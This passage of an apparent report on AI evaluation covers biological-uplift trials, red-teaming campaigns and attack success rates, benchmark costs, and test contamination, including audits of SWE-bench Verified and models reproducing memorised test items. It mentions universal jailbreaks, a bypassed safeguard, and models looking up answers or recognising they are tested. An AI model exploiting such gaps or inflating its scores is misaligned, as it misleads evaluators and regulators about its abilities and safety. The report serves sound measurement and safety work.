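Four people with AI models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The difference could easily be due to chance, but so few people finished that the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with the models and 55 per cent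 without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered. AI most likely gave a modest benefit of uncertain size, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

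Computer-based tests gave more alarming results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied 10 novices from outside science and 47 with scientific and programming backgrounds. On a test of difficult virology questions, novices with AI help scored 28 per cent and leading experts averaged 22 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Answering such questions is different from growing cells, but hands-on skill was not the only obstacle in the laboratory. Researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and from RAND read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Newer models may make fewer of those mistakes, so the trial's result should not reassure anyone about them.

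Developers' own trials are much smaller. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. The company reported significant uplift, but one unusually able or unlucky chemist in a comparison group of three could change the result.

### What a campaign can find that a fixed test would miss

A tester can follow up on unexpected answers. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told *The New York Times* that a chatbot he tested gave him parts of a hypothetical attack he had not requested, "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it" (SFist, *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons*, 2026). A benchmark would probably have graded only the answer to the original question. The company added safeguards after his testing, but Relman considered them insufficient.

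Campaigns are also better suited to testing the product that people will use. When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. The classifiers flagged Anthropic's cybersecurity benchmarks so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and the company did not report separate scores for it. Those benchmarks could show that the safeguards recognise an obvious request, but not whether a persistent person would find a less obvious one that the safeguards miss.

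Finally, experts can use knowledge that nobody should publish. A detailed answer key for a question about weapons could help an attacker, but a specialist can judge the model's answer without writing the key down. The AI Security Institute says that detailed threat models often need highly sensitive information about routes to harm and the people who might take them. It limits access to staff who need to know, and uses code names for companies and tests. Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot repeat the work or check the judgement.

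### When two attack success rates can be compared

Many campaigns summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues use measurement theory, the study of how numbers relate to what they are meant to represent, to set two conditions for comparing these rates fairly. They find that published comparisons often fail to meet them.

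The first condition is conceptual coherence, which means that the two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing. Suppose two teams test the same model with the same 100 harmful requests, and the model complies with each request 2 per cent of the time. Team A tries each request once and reports a success rate of about 2 per cent. Team B tries each request 50 times and counts it as a success if any attempt works. Its expected rate is

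1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or 64 per cent. Neither team has made a mistake. Team A has estimated how often a single attempt works, and Team B has estimated how often a persistent attacker gets through at least once.

Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem in a real study, which reported success rates of 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for a rival. The researchers had drawn 392 responses per request for their own method and one for the rival. Chouldechova's team then tested an older open-weight model by repeating unmodified requests 50 times each, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. Some apparently sophisticated attacks may therefore owe much of their success to repetition.

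Their second condition is measurement validity, which means that the rate must accurately measure what it is supposed to. Most large campaigns use an AI judge to decide which attacks worked. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose the two teams now make one attempt per request on a weaker model, and half of those attempts really work. Team A's judge recognises 76 per cent of successes and miscounts 16 per cent of failures, so the team reports 46 per cent. Team B's judge recognises 90 per cent and miscounts 30 per cent, so the team reports 60 per cent. Both judges are right 80 per cent of the time, yet the reported rates differ by 14 points.

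Using the same judge would not necessarily solve this, because a judge may make more mistakes with one model's style of answer or with one kind of attack. The requests can also be invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about politics that were labelled as forbidden in a published test, and found that only one clearly broke the AI company's rules.

Results from recent campaigns can also be hard to compare. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes automated attacks based on 7,826 harmful requests, with responses judged by a panel of five AI models, at least four of which had to agree. It counted 620 harmful responses from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. These totals are not a direct comparison of how easy the models were to break, because the study used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1 and ran only part of one campaign against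 Fable 5. It discloses both differences, but a reader who saw only the totals would miss them.

How skilfully testers search also affects what they find. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), expert-guided searches found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random searches on the same vulnerable models. Definitions of "universal" vary. The leaderboard counts a jailbreak as universal if it works more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one area of misuse, whereas *Constitutional Classifiers++* requires an approach that works across all eight of its questions.

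### Finding flaws and ranking models

Defenders of red-teaming can reply that its purpose is to find flaws, not to rank models. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this for campaigns that serve as an "existence proof", showing that a bad behaviour is possible. A developer that receives a transcript of a successful attack can reproduce it and start on a fix without knowing how often the attack works or how a competitor's model would have done.

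The reply is much weaker when somebody uses a campaign to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a model can replace scarce world-class experts. In the June 2026 version of the rice exercise, two of three generalist teams outperformed every specialist team. In September, with a newer model and five teams, the specialists were slightly ahead. With so few teams, the change could easily reflect who took part rather than the newer model being worse at closing the gap in expertise. The November exercise used different tasks, involving rare-earth metals and viruses that infect bacteria. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents, complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have crossed the threshold. The complaint is fair, because applying a threshold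 means comparing results with a fixed line.

Regulators also need to know how a model compares with others. The Amazon report showed that one of Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed, but export controls make sense only if the bypass gave people something they could not easily get elsewhere. After the controls were already in place, Anthropic tested other models on the one flaw for which Fable 5 had demonstrated an exploit. All of them could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it was the right test to run.

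Some comparisons between campaigns are still informative. The AI Security Institute's red-teamers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, about 40 times as long, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Because the same organisation did both tests, this is better evidence than success rates from two unrelated campaigns. If its staff became more skilled between the tests, the safeguards improved by more than the figure suggests. But the institute usually tests each red-team scenario only once, so a single lucky discovery could change such a figure considerably.

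A campaign that will inform a release decision or a regulation could set aside part of its time for a fixed exercise that uses the same requests, number of attempts and validated judge for every model. The testers would report the success rate from this exercise separately and spend the remaining time following leads.

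## What each approach costs and when reuse pays

Evaluators pay most of the cost of a reusable test before they test the first model. A red-teaming campaign costs less to start, but they pay for most of the work again with each new model. Which approach is cheaper therefore depends largely on how many models they can test before the reusable test loses its value, and also on several costs that published prices usually leave out.

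### What an evaluator pays for

Building the tasks can take longer than everything else combined. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test built for OpenAI, requires an agent to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The team wrote a grading rubric for each paper with one of the paper's original authors, and each rubric took several weeks from first reading to final approval. Together the rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria. If each rubric took three weeks of one person's time, all 20 would take more than a year of skilled work.

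Evaluators also need something to compare a score with, which often means paying people to attempt the same tasks. Starace and colleagues recruited machine-learning PhDs for three of the papers. The PhDs' best attempts scored 41.4 per cent after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6 per cent for OpenAI's o1 model. Hugging Face reports that METR's RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, has a human baseline of 71 expert attempts. Each attempt was limited to eight hours, so the baseline took up to 568 hours of expert time.

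Evaluation software takes work to set up and maintain. Before building the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues found that setting up one benchmark could take a person-week. Their shared software cut this to hours, but they still had to make repairs, for example when OpenAI removed an API setting and several agent scaffolds stopped working.

Model companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. An agent uses many tokens because its scaffold usually resends the whole history of the task to the model at every step. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that handle construction finance, about 97 per cent of the tokens were input of this kind. The test is small, with 40 tasks and five attempts at each, so a complete run cost less than $3 for models with downloadable weights and would cost an estimated $57 for Claude Opus 4.8. Agent tests can therefore be cheap,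 but the cost rises quickly with longer tasks and larger task sets.

Grading can be expensive in time or money when a program cannot check the answer. A human expert needed tens of hours to grade one PaperBench attempt. OpenAI's small o3-mini model did it for about $66 and scored 0.83 on a measure of agreement with expert graders that runs from 0 to 1. The larger o1 model scored 0.84, but Hugging Face estimates it would cost about $830 per attempt. Paying more than 12 times as much for a 0.01 improvement would be hard to justify.

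Repeating a test multiplies the usage and grading costs but leaves the building cost unchanged. Nearly every cost includes expert labour, since specialists write tasks, set baselines, check graders and read transcripts. This labour is often the main expense in a red-teaming campaign.

### What published prices include

Benchmark prices are easy to misread because "a run" can mean one model on one test or dozens of such pairings. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collects the costs of 242 agent runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which total about $46,000. The table compares some of these costs with other well-known prices.

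| Test | What the price covers | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, 2022 | One language model answering questions in 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 for models available through a paid service | Hugging Face |
| GAIA | One agent attempting 165 research and reasoning tasks once | Median $140, maximum $2,829 | Ndzomga |
| PaperBench | One agent attempting 20 papers once, with grading | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |
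| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 rollouts | About $40,000 | Kapoor and colleagues |
| The same leaderboard with eight repeats | Eight times as many rollouts | About $320,000 | Hugging Face |

The 2022 price list for HELM, a broad collection of language tests from Stanford University, is mainly of historical interest because the models in it are long out of date. Evaluators ran the open models on their own hardware, using 540 to 4,200 hours of processor time per model. The GAIA maximum is the price before discounts for text the model has already processed.

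The PaperBench figure is an estimate based on prices for o1, an older model. It consists of about $8,000 for the agent's attempts, $1,320 for grading and a small amount for rented processors. It excludes the cost of the PhDs and of the weeks spent on each rubric.

The leaderboard cost $40,000 for 21,730 rollouts, or about $1.84 each on average. The cost per rollout varied widely, and the average mostly covers single attempts. Hugging Face multiplied the $40,000 by eight to estimate what more reliable results would cost, but nobody has reported spending the resulting $320,000. Repeated runs would matter to a company planning to let an agent handle refunds, because an agent's success can be erratic. On one set of customer-service tasks, performance fell from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row.

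The price of running an evaluation varies at least as much between models as between tests, so evaluators need to know which models they will test before they can set a budget. Abbas and colleagues estimated what three of the evaluations in their library would cost at April 2025 prices. The hardest level of GAIA would cost $1,265 on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $9.37 on DeepSeek-R1, a difference of about 135 times. Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, would cost $197 and $1.57 on the same two models.

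More recent prices vary just as widely. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists what one pass through each benchmark cost in June 2026 for three frontier models using the same scaffold. The software-repair test SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935, GAIA between $122 and $1,305, and a version of SWE-bench with images between $641 and $2,270. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most expensive model on SWE-bench Verified and the cheapest on the version with images, so the price per token is a poor guide to the total cost, which depends heavily on how many steps a model takes.

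A larger bill does not reliably mean a better result. Hugging Face notes that on a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42 per cent. Someone testing for dangerous abilities might have to pay for both, because it was not obvious beforehand which would do better.

### Why falling prices have not made testing cheaper

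*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of five to ten each year. The estimate combines token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens models used on those tests.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on those tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The two trends are compatible because newer models are often larger and generate much more text while reasoning. If the price of computation falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, the bill rises tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues also found that, across all the models in their data, whatever their scores, the cost of a benchmark run stayed level or increased.

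The rising trend is based on only five to seven record-setting models per test, so the exact rate is very uncertain. The direction still matters when planning a reusable test, because frontier evaluators need to test the newest models, and those have been getting more expensive to test. A budget based on last year's price per model could easily be too small.

### Why question sets shrink more than agent tests

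Asking fewer questions can make evaluations with fixed question sets much cheaper. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) introduced Flash-HELM, which gives every model a small sample of questions, then gives more only to the models near the top, where the exact order matters most. This reduced computation by a factor of up to 200 while keeping the ranking very close to the original. According to Hugging Face, other researchers cut the multiple-choice test MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 per cent.

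Such cuts work partly because these tests have far more questions than they need. For a randomly chosen set of n questions, the standard error of a score p is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

A model that gets 70 per cent of 14,000 questions right has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, which rises to only 1.2 points with a tenth of the questions. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on work through a computer's command line, has 89 tasks. At the same score, a test of that size has a standard error of 4.9 points. Cutting it to nine tasks would raise the error to about 15 points, too large to separate most frontier models. Choosing the tasks carefully works better than choosing them at random, but it can't add information that the full test lacks.

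A small subset of tasks that ranks agents correctly with one scaffold may rank them wrongly with another. Removing tasks also does not reduce the cost of each remaining task, which is still a long rollout with many calls to the model.

Ndzomga's solution is to keep only tasks that 30 to 70 per cent of earlier agents solved. The reason for this range comes from the theory of educational testing, where the information a task gives about ability is proportional to

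p(1 − p),

with p now the chance of solving the task. The value is 0.25 when half of agents succeed and less than 0.05 when 95 per cent do. Across seven agent benchmarks, the rule removed between 44 and 70 per cent of tasks, which makes a run roughly 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper. Hugging Face gives the range as 2 to 3.5 times.

The short and full versions ranked agents similarly, with an average correlation of 0.94. Score predictions were much less reliable when the agents or scaffolds changed. Choosing the tasks also requires results from five to ten agents on the full test, and the method failed on a scientific programming benchmark where only four of 65 tasks fell in the middle range.

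These limits are serious for safety work. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold needs the model's score, and its rank is little help. The rule also discards the hardest tasks, which earlier agents almost never solved and which may be the first to reveal a new dangerous ability. Short versions therefore suit routine comparisons between releases better than decisions about a threshold.

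Shi and colleagues reduce the cost of each task with software that stops an agent's run once success or failure looks nearly certain. In one 45-step software-repair run, the agent made its only change to the source code, a correct one, at step 23 and spent the remaining steps checking it. Stopping early removed 13 to 26 per cent of steps on three benchmarks and changed each agent's score by one or two percentage points on average. The software correctly predicted the outcome of 89 to 97 per cent of the runs it stopped.

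Even if an evaluator could combine the largest savings from both methods, the number of steps would fall by a factor of about 4.5, far short of 200. Early stopping also relies on new agents failing in the same ways as old ones. The software learned from more than 21,000 past rollouts, and a stronger model might recover from a position where all its predecessors failed.

### Larger token budgets and the price of a sound run

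Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent may use on each task. This keeps costs predictable, but a model that runs out of tokens gets the same score of zero as one that could never have solved the task. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence in 2026 that common limits make frontier models look weaker than they are.

The first evidence came from hacking exercises that the institute ran with the security company Irregular. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and about 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Success increased by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled, so steady improvement requires exponentially more tokens.

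AISI's later *More compute, more capability* estimates the task length, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For the best models on AISI's hacking exercises, this was about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Measured progress over the previous year was also about 60 per cent faster with the larger limit. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight limit cuts off the tasks that would show the most a model can do.

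The effect varies widely by subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave models much larger inference budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
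| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The two software tests gained little partly because their usual limits were already high. The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a medical test, raising the limit from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added just 0.3 points. Evaluators should therefore raise the limit on a sample of tasks first and pay for a full run at the higher limit only if scores are still rising.

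McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. A budget that was adequate for last year's model may be too low for this year's, even if the questions have not changed. A fair comparison could mean retesting the old model with the larger budget, which adds to the cost.

A single large attempt is affordable. In the work with Irregular, AISI's attempts cost around $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit, and none reached $60. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each. In the earlier example of a developer with 500 hacking tasks and four attempts at each, testing one model would cost about $3,700 at the leaderboard's average of $1.84 per rollout, or $20,000 at $10 per rollout.

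Irregular suggests choosing a budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The cost per success is high with a very small budget because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to agents that are stuck. The lowest point is useful for estimating what an attack would cost an ordinary criminal. A government worried about a well-funded attacker should use a larger budget, because such an attacker might be willing to pay for rare, late successes.

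### What bespoke work costs

Prices for red-teaming are much harder to establish. The available figures for the campaigns described so far are hours, prompts and numbers of participants, so estimating a price requires assuming pay rates. Contracts between developers and testing companies are usually private. The amounts of bounties and prize pools are public, but they pay only the people who succeeded. Ten others may have each spent a week and earned nothing, so the reward can be far below the value of the work.

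Converting hours to dollars gives a rough sense of scale. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Claude Fable 5.1. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $14,800 before model usage, management and the developer's own review. Ten people took part in the 16-hour rice exercise, which makes 160 hours, or $32,000 at the same rate. Neither sum is a disclosed price, and scarce specialists in biological weapons may charge much more. Automated attackers can do some of this work, and their costs are more like those of a benchmark.

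Controlled trials cost much more. If every participant in Active Site's laboratory study had attended in full, they would have spent nearly 24,000 hours on it, and at $20 an hour their time alone would be worth about $477,000. The study also lasted eight weeks, so an evaluator could not repeat such a trial for every new model even with enough money.

Public cost figures exist for some one-off tests of what an agent can do, although these tests are not red-teaming. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The experiment cost about $1,000. Writing the app used only $25 of tokens, and nearly all the rest went on the agent repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review, so the total does not include the researchers' time. They also surveyed similar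 projects and found costs from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relationship to difficulty. An Anthropic experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler cost about $20,000.

These experiments also show why a bespoke test can be cheaper than a benchmark of similar tasks. The researchers didn't have to write an automatic scoring rule or make the setting identical for the next model, and people could help when the agent met an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. But the researchers could not reliably compare models, and someone with relevant expertise had to spend considerable time judging the result.

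### When reuse is cheaper

A simple rule brings these costs together. Let F be the cost of building a reusable test, including its tasks, baselines and software. Let m be the cost of using it on one model, including upkeep, and let B be the cost of one bespoke campaign. L is the number of models the evaluator tests before the test loses its value. The reusable test costs F + Lm in total, and a fresh campaign for each model costs LB. Reuse is cheaper when

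F + Lm < LB,

which, as long as B is greater than m, means

L > F / (B − m).

If B is less than or equal to m, reuse never pays, however long the test lasts.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the developer's 500 hacking tasks cost $600 each to write, check and calibrate against human performance, so F is $300,000. Testing one model costs $20,000 in usage and $10,000 in upkeep and staff time, so m is $30,000. For the campaign, four security specialists work for two weeks at $200 an hour, which comes to $64,000. Another $16,000 pays for organisation, model usage and the report, so B is $80,000. Then

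300,000 / (80,000 − 30,000) = 6.

At six models the two approaches cost the same, and reuse becomes cheaper from the seventh.

| Models tested before the test loses its value | Reusable test | A campaign for each model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $420,000 | $320,000 |
| 6 | $480,000 | $480,000 |
| 10 | $600,000 | $800,000 |

Whether the developer saves money depends on how long the test stays useful. With the same tasks and prices, it saves $200,000 if the test lasts for ten models, but loses $100,000 if the answers leak or the top models all reach similar scores after four.

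L is measured in models, not months, which favours organisations that test many models. An institute that tests 12 models a year would break even in six months, while a developer that releases three a year would need two years. Few hard benchmarks have stayed hard for two years.

The break-even point is also sensitive to m, the figure most likely to grow. If the developer doubles the number of attempts, or gives the agent enough extra tokens to double the usage bill, m rises to $50,000 and the break-even point moves from six models to ten. If it instead replaces a tenth of the tasks after each model to keep the test fresh, that adds $30,000 to the original m and moves the break-even point to 15 models. A developer could have good reasons to make both changes, which would raise m to $80,000, equal to the price of a campaign.

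Savings lower the break-even point but have less effect here. Halving the usage bill with a shorter task list would lower it from six models to five. As with short agent tests generally, the shorter list would make sense only if the developer needed a ranking.

Nobody knows L when they decide to build. Because the saving rises by a fixed amount with each additional model, an evaluator who can absorb a loss can base the decision on the expected saving. If a test is equally likely to last for three models or for 12, the average is 7.5 and the expected saving is $75,000. But there is an even chance of losing $150,000, so an organisation with a small budget might sensibly prefer campaigns, which it can stop at any time.

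Whether reuse pays can differ between layers of an evaluation. A leaked question ruins a task but not the software that ran it, so a sandbox or logging system has much longer to repay its cost. The developer in the example might reasonably borrow or build lasting software even if it expected its 500 tasks to be useful for only four models.

All of this assumes that the benchmark and the campaign answer the same question. Sometimes they roughly do, for example when a developer wants to know whether a model can exploit a familiar type of software flaw without human help. More often, the 500 tasks estimate how frequently the model succeeds at hacking, while the specialists look for a way past its safeguards. The cheaper method may then leave the developer's question unanswered, and a developer with both questions has to pay for both methods.

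## How test sets lose their value after publication

A reusable test usually starts to lose its value when its authors publish it. Once the questions and answers are online, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a model with internet access may look them up. A test can also lose value without any leak, because models improve and the test's mistakes matter more.

### Five causes and the evidence for each

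| Cause | What happens | Usual effect on scores | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Questions, answers or hidden grading rules enter the training data | Too high | The model reproduces test items that nobody gave it |
| Tuning | The developer trains on similar tasks or the test's format, without the items themselves | Too high as a measure of general ability | Scores fall after small changes to familiar tasks |
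| Saturation | Top models solve almost everything | Accurate, but too close together to separate models | The same models separate again on harder tasks |
| Faulty items | The test rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones | Often too low for the best models | Experts find mistakes in items that strong models keep failing |
| Finding answers or recognising the test | The model looks up answers, or behaves differently because it knows it is being tested | Too high for ability, too favourable for behaviour | Transcripts show the search or the recognition |

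These causes need different remedies, but an evaluator who sees only the score cannot tell them apart. Harder tasks help with saturation but don't fix a faulty scoring rule. The direction of the error also matters for safety. A leaked hacking test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which could delay a harmless release. A test that rejects working attacks could make a dangerous model look safe.

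### SWE-bench Verified, from publication to withdrawal

SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether a model can fix real software bugs, had several of these problems. The original SWE-bench was published in 2023 and drew on 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, then writes a change. It passes if the changed code passes tests that the model never sees.

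Some of those hidden tests rejected correct repairs. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Developers widely reported scores on it when they released models. Eighteen months later, on 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting these scores and advised other developers to stop too.

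OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining problems were hard or faulty. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked the faults they found.

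The reviewers found material faults in 82 of the audited problems (59.4 per cent). In 49, the hidden tests required a detail of the repair that the description did not mention. One required a particular function name, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In 26 others, the tests checked for extra features. One of these came from a repair that had fixed three bugs, and the tests checked all three although the description mentioned only one. The remaining seven had other faults.

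The 59.4 per cent is not the fault rate of the whole test, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model struggled with. As a share of all 500 problems, 82 is 16.4 per cent. That was a minor nuisance when models failed most of the test, but it became a serious one near the top. If d is the share of problems that no honest answer can pass and s is a model's score, then faults account for

d / (1 − s)

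of the model's failures. With d at 16.4 per cent, a model that scores 50 per cent owes about a third of its failures to faults. At 80.9 per cent the share is about 86 per cent, and a perfect programmer could not score above 83.6 per cent.

The formula assumes that no model passes a faulty problem, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the description never mentioned. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the approximate later version of the software that introduced the setting. The software's public release notes contained this information, so the model could have learned it without seeing the benchmark. A test built from public code can leak this way from the day it is published.

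OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem for up to 15 turns: OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three reproduced task details or repairs for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a description and its repair when given only the problem's ID. Because GPT-5 had access to the correct repairs and could have revealed them, a second AI judge checked the strongest cases for such hints.

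These results show that each model had seen some of the material, but not how many of the 500 problems each one remembered or how much that raised its score. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test, which may be true but is more than its evidence shows. The test's faults were reason enough to retire it, because they left so little room for scores to improve.

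The top models' scores were also too close for the test to distinguish the models reliably. If two models each score about 80 per cent on 500 problems, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points when only their total scores are known. A gap of less than five points could easily be due to chance, and the best score had risen by only six points in half a year.

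OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and acknowledged that its probe had found some contamination there too. It withdrew the recommendation less than ten months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

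Repairing a test can raise scores even when the models have not improved. A post collected by the link site backlist reports that version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a command-line test, fixed 31 per cent of the tasks in version 2.0, and every model's score rose by 6 to 12 points. Comparing an old model's score on version 2.0 with a new model's score on version 2.1 would therefore overstate the improvement in ability.

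### How much models remember

Keeping a published test out of training data is difficult even for a careful developer. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how people copy new tests into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets. A developer who removes the original may miss the copies. Training a new model on an older model's output can also pass test material to the new model.

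Earlier audits mostly searched training data for text that matched a test. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite one that flagged more than 90 per cent of the examples in some benchmarks used for GPT-3, and another that found significant contamination in over 16 per cent of MMLU for Llama 2. These figures measure overlap and cannot show whether the model learned anything from it.

In November 2026, Qin, Xie and colleagues used a stricter method in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. They studied four base models, which have been trained on a huge body of text but not yet trained further to act as assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model will continue the pattern with more questions, and the researchers checked whether these were real questions from the same test that had not appeared in the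 prompt.

A match counted only if the model reproduced the complete question, all its answer options and the correct answer. For a programming problem, the model had to reproduce the official solution; a different working program did not count. A match could differ from the original in capital letters and spacing but not in wording. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems from 2021, and copied a misspelling of "example".

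The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, with every leaked item marked wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval items reproduced | GPQA science items reproduced | Original average | Average with leaked items at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 34.6% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
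| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE lost 16.6 points and fell from first place to last. The loss measures how much of its score depends on leaked items. It does not measure the model's real ability, because ERNIE could presumably have solved some of those items anyway, since HumanEval is now easy for good models. If it could have solved 70 per cent of the items for which it lost credit, its average would be about 80.2 and it would still be first. At 50 per cent, its average would be about 76.9, below Hy3-preview's. The evidence that ERNIE trained on test items is very strong, but its true rank is unknown.

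The strict rule also misses some exposure. HumanEval+ uses the same programming problems as HumanEval with more thorough grading, so a model that has memorised the original problems has an advantage on both tests. Yet ERNIE's rate of exact matches on HumanEval+ was only 6.1 per cent, probably because the official solutions are different. The rule can also overstate exposure. All four models matched 12 to 15 per cent of WinoGrande, which consists of near-identical pairs of sentences. A model given one sentence can often write the other, so Qin and colleagues did not treat those matches as leaks.

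### What exposure does to a score

Memorised text shows that a model was exposed to a test set, but measuring the effect requires comparing the model with the same model without the exposure. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) made that comparison experimentally, using 2,048 newly written tasks involving database queries or short Python programs. Each task had four possible answers, and an arbitrary private fact determined which one was right, so a model could not work out the answer by reasoning.

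Singh trained two versions of each model, one on the private facts for half the tasks and the other on those for the remaining half. For every task, he could then compare a version that had seen the fact with one that had not, which rules out the possibility that the leaked tasks were easier.

| Model and type of task | Without exposure | With exposure | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
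| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 |

Rewording the tasks barely reduced the gains, which then ranged from 3.21 to 10.31 points. Renaming the tables and data fields left gains of 2.80 to 5.60 points. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that rephrasing a leaked question makes it safe to reuse.

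Subtracting these gains from a real benchmark score would not reliably correct it. The models without exposure were guessing, with a one-in-four chance of being right, whereas a capable model can already solve many ordinary test questions and gains less from having seen them. Singh also repeated each training record 32 times during a short final stage of training, rather than including a test once among trillions of words. Even within his experiment, the gain varied by a factor of more than three. A model that has memorised a test as thoroughly as ERNIE memorised HumanEval could gain much more.

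### Tuning towards a familiar test

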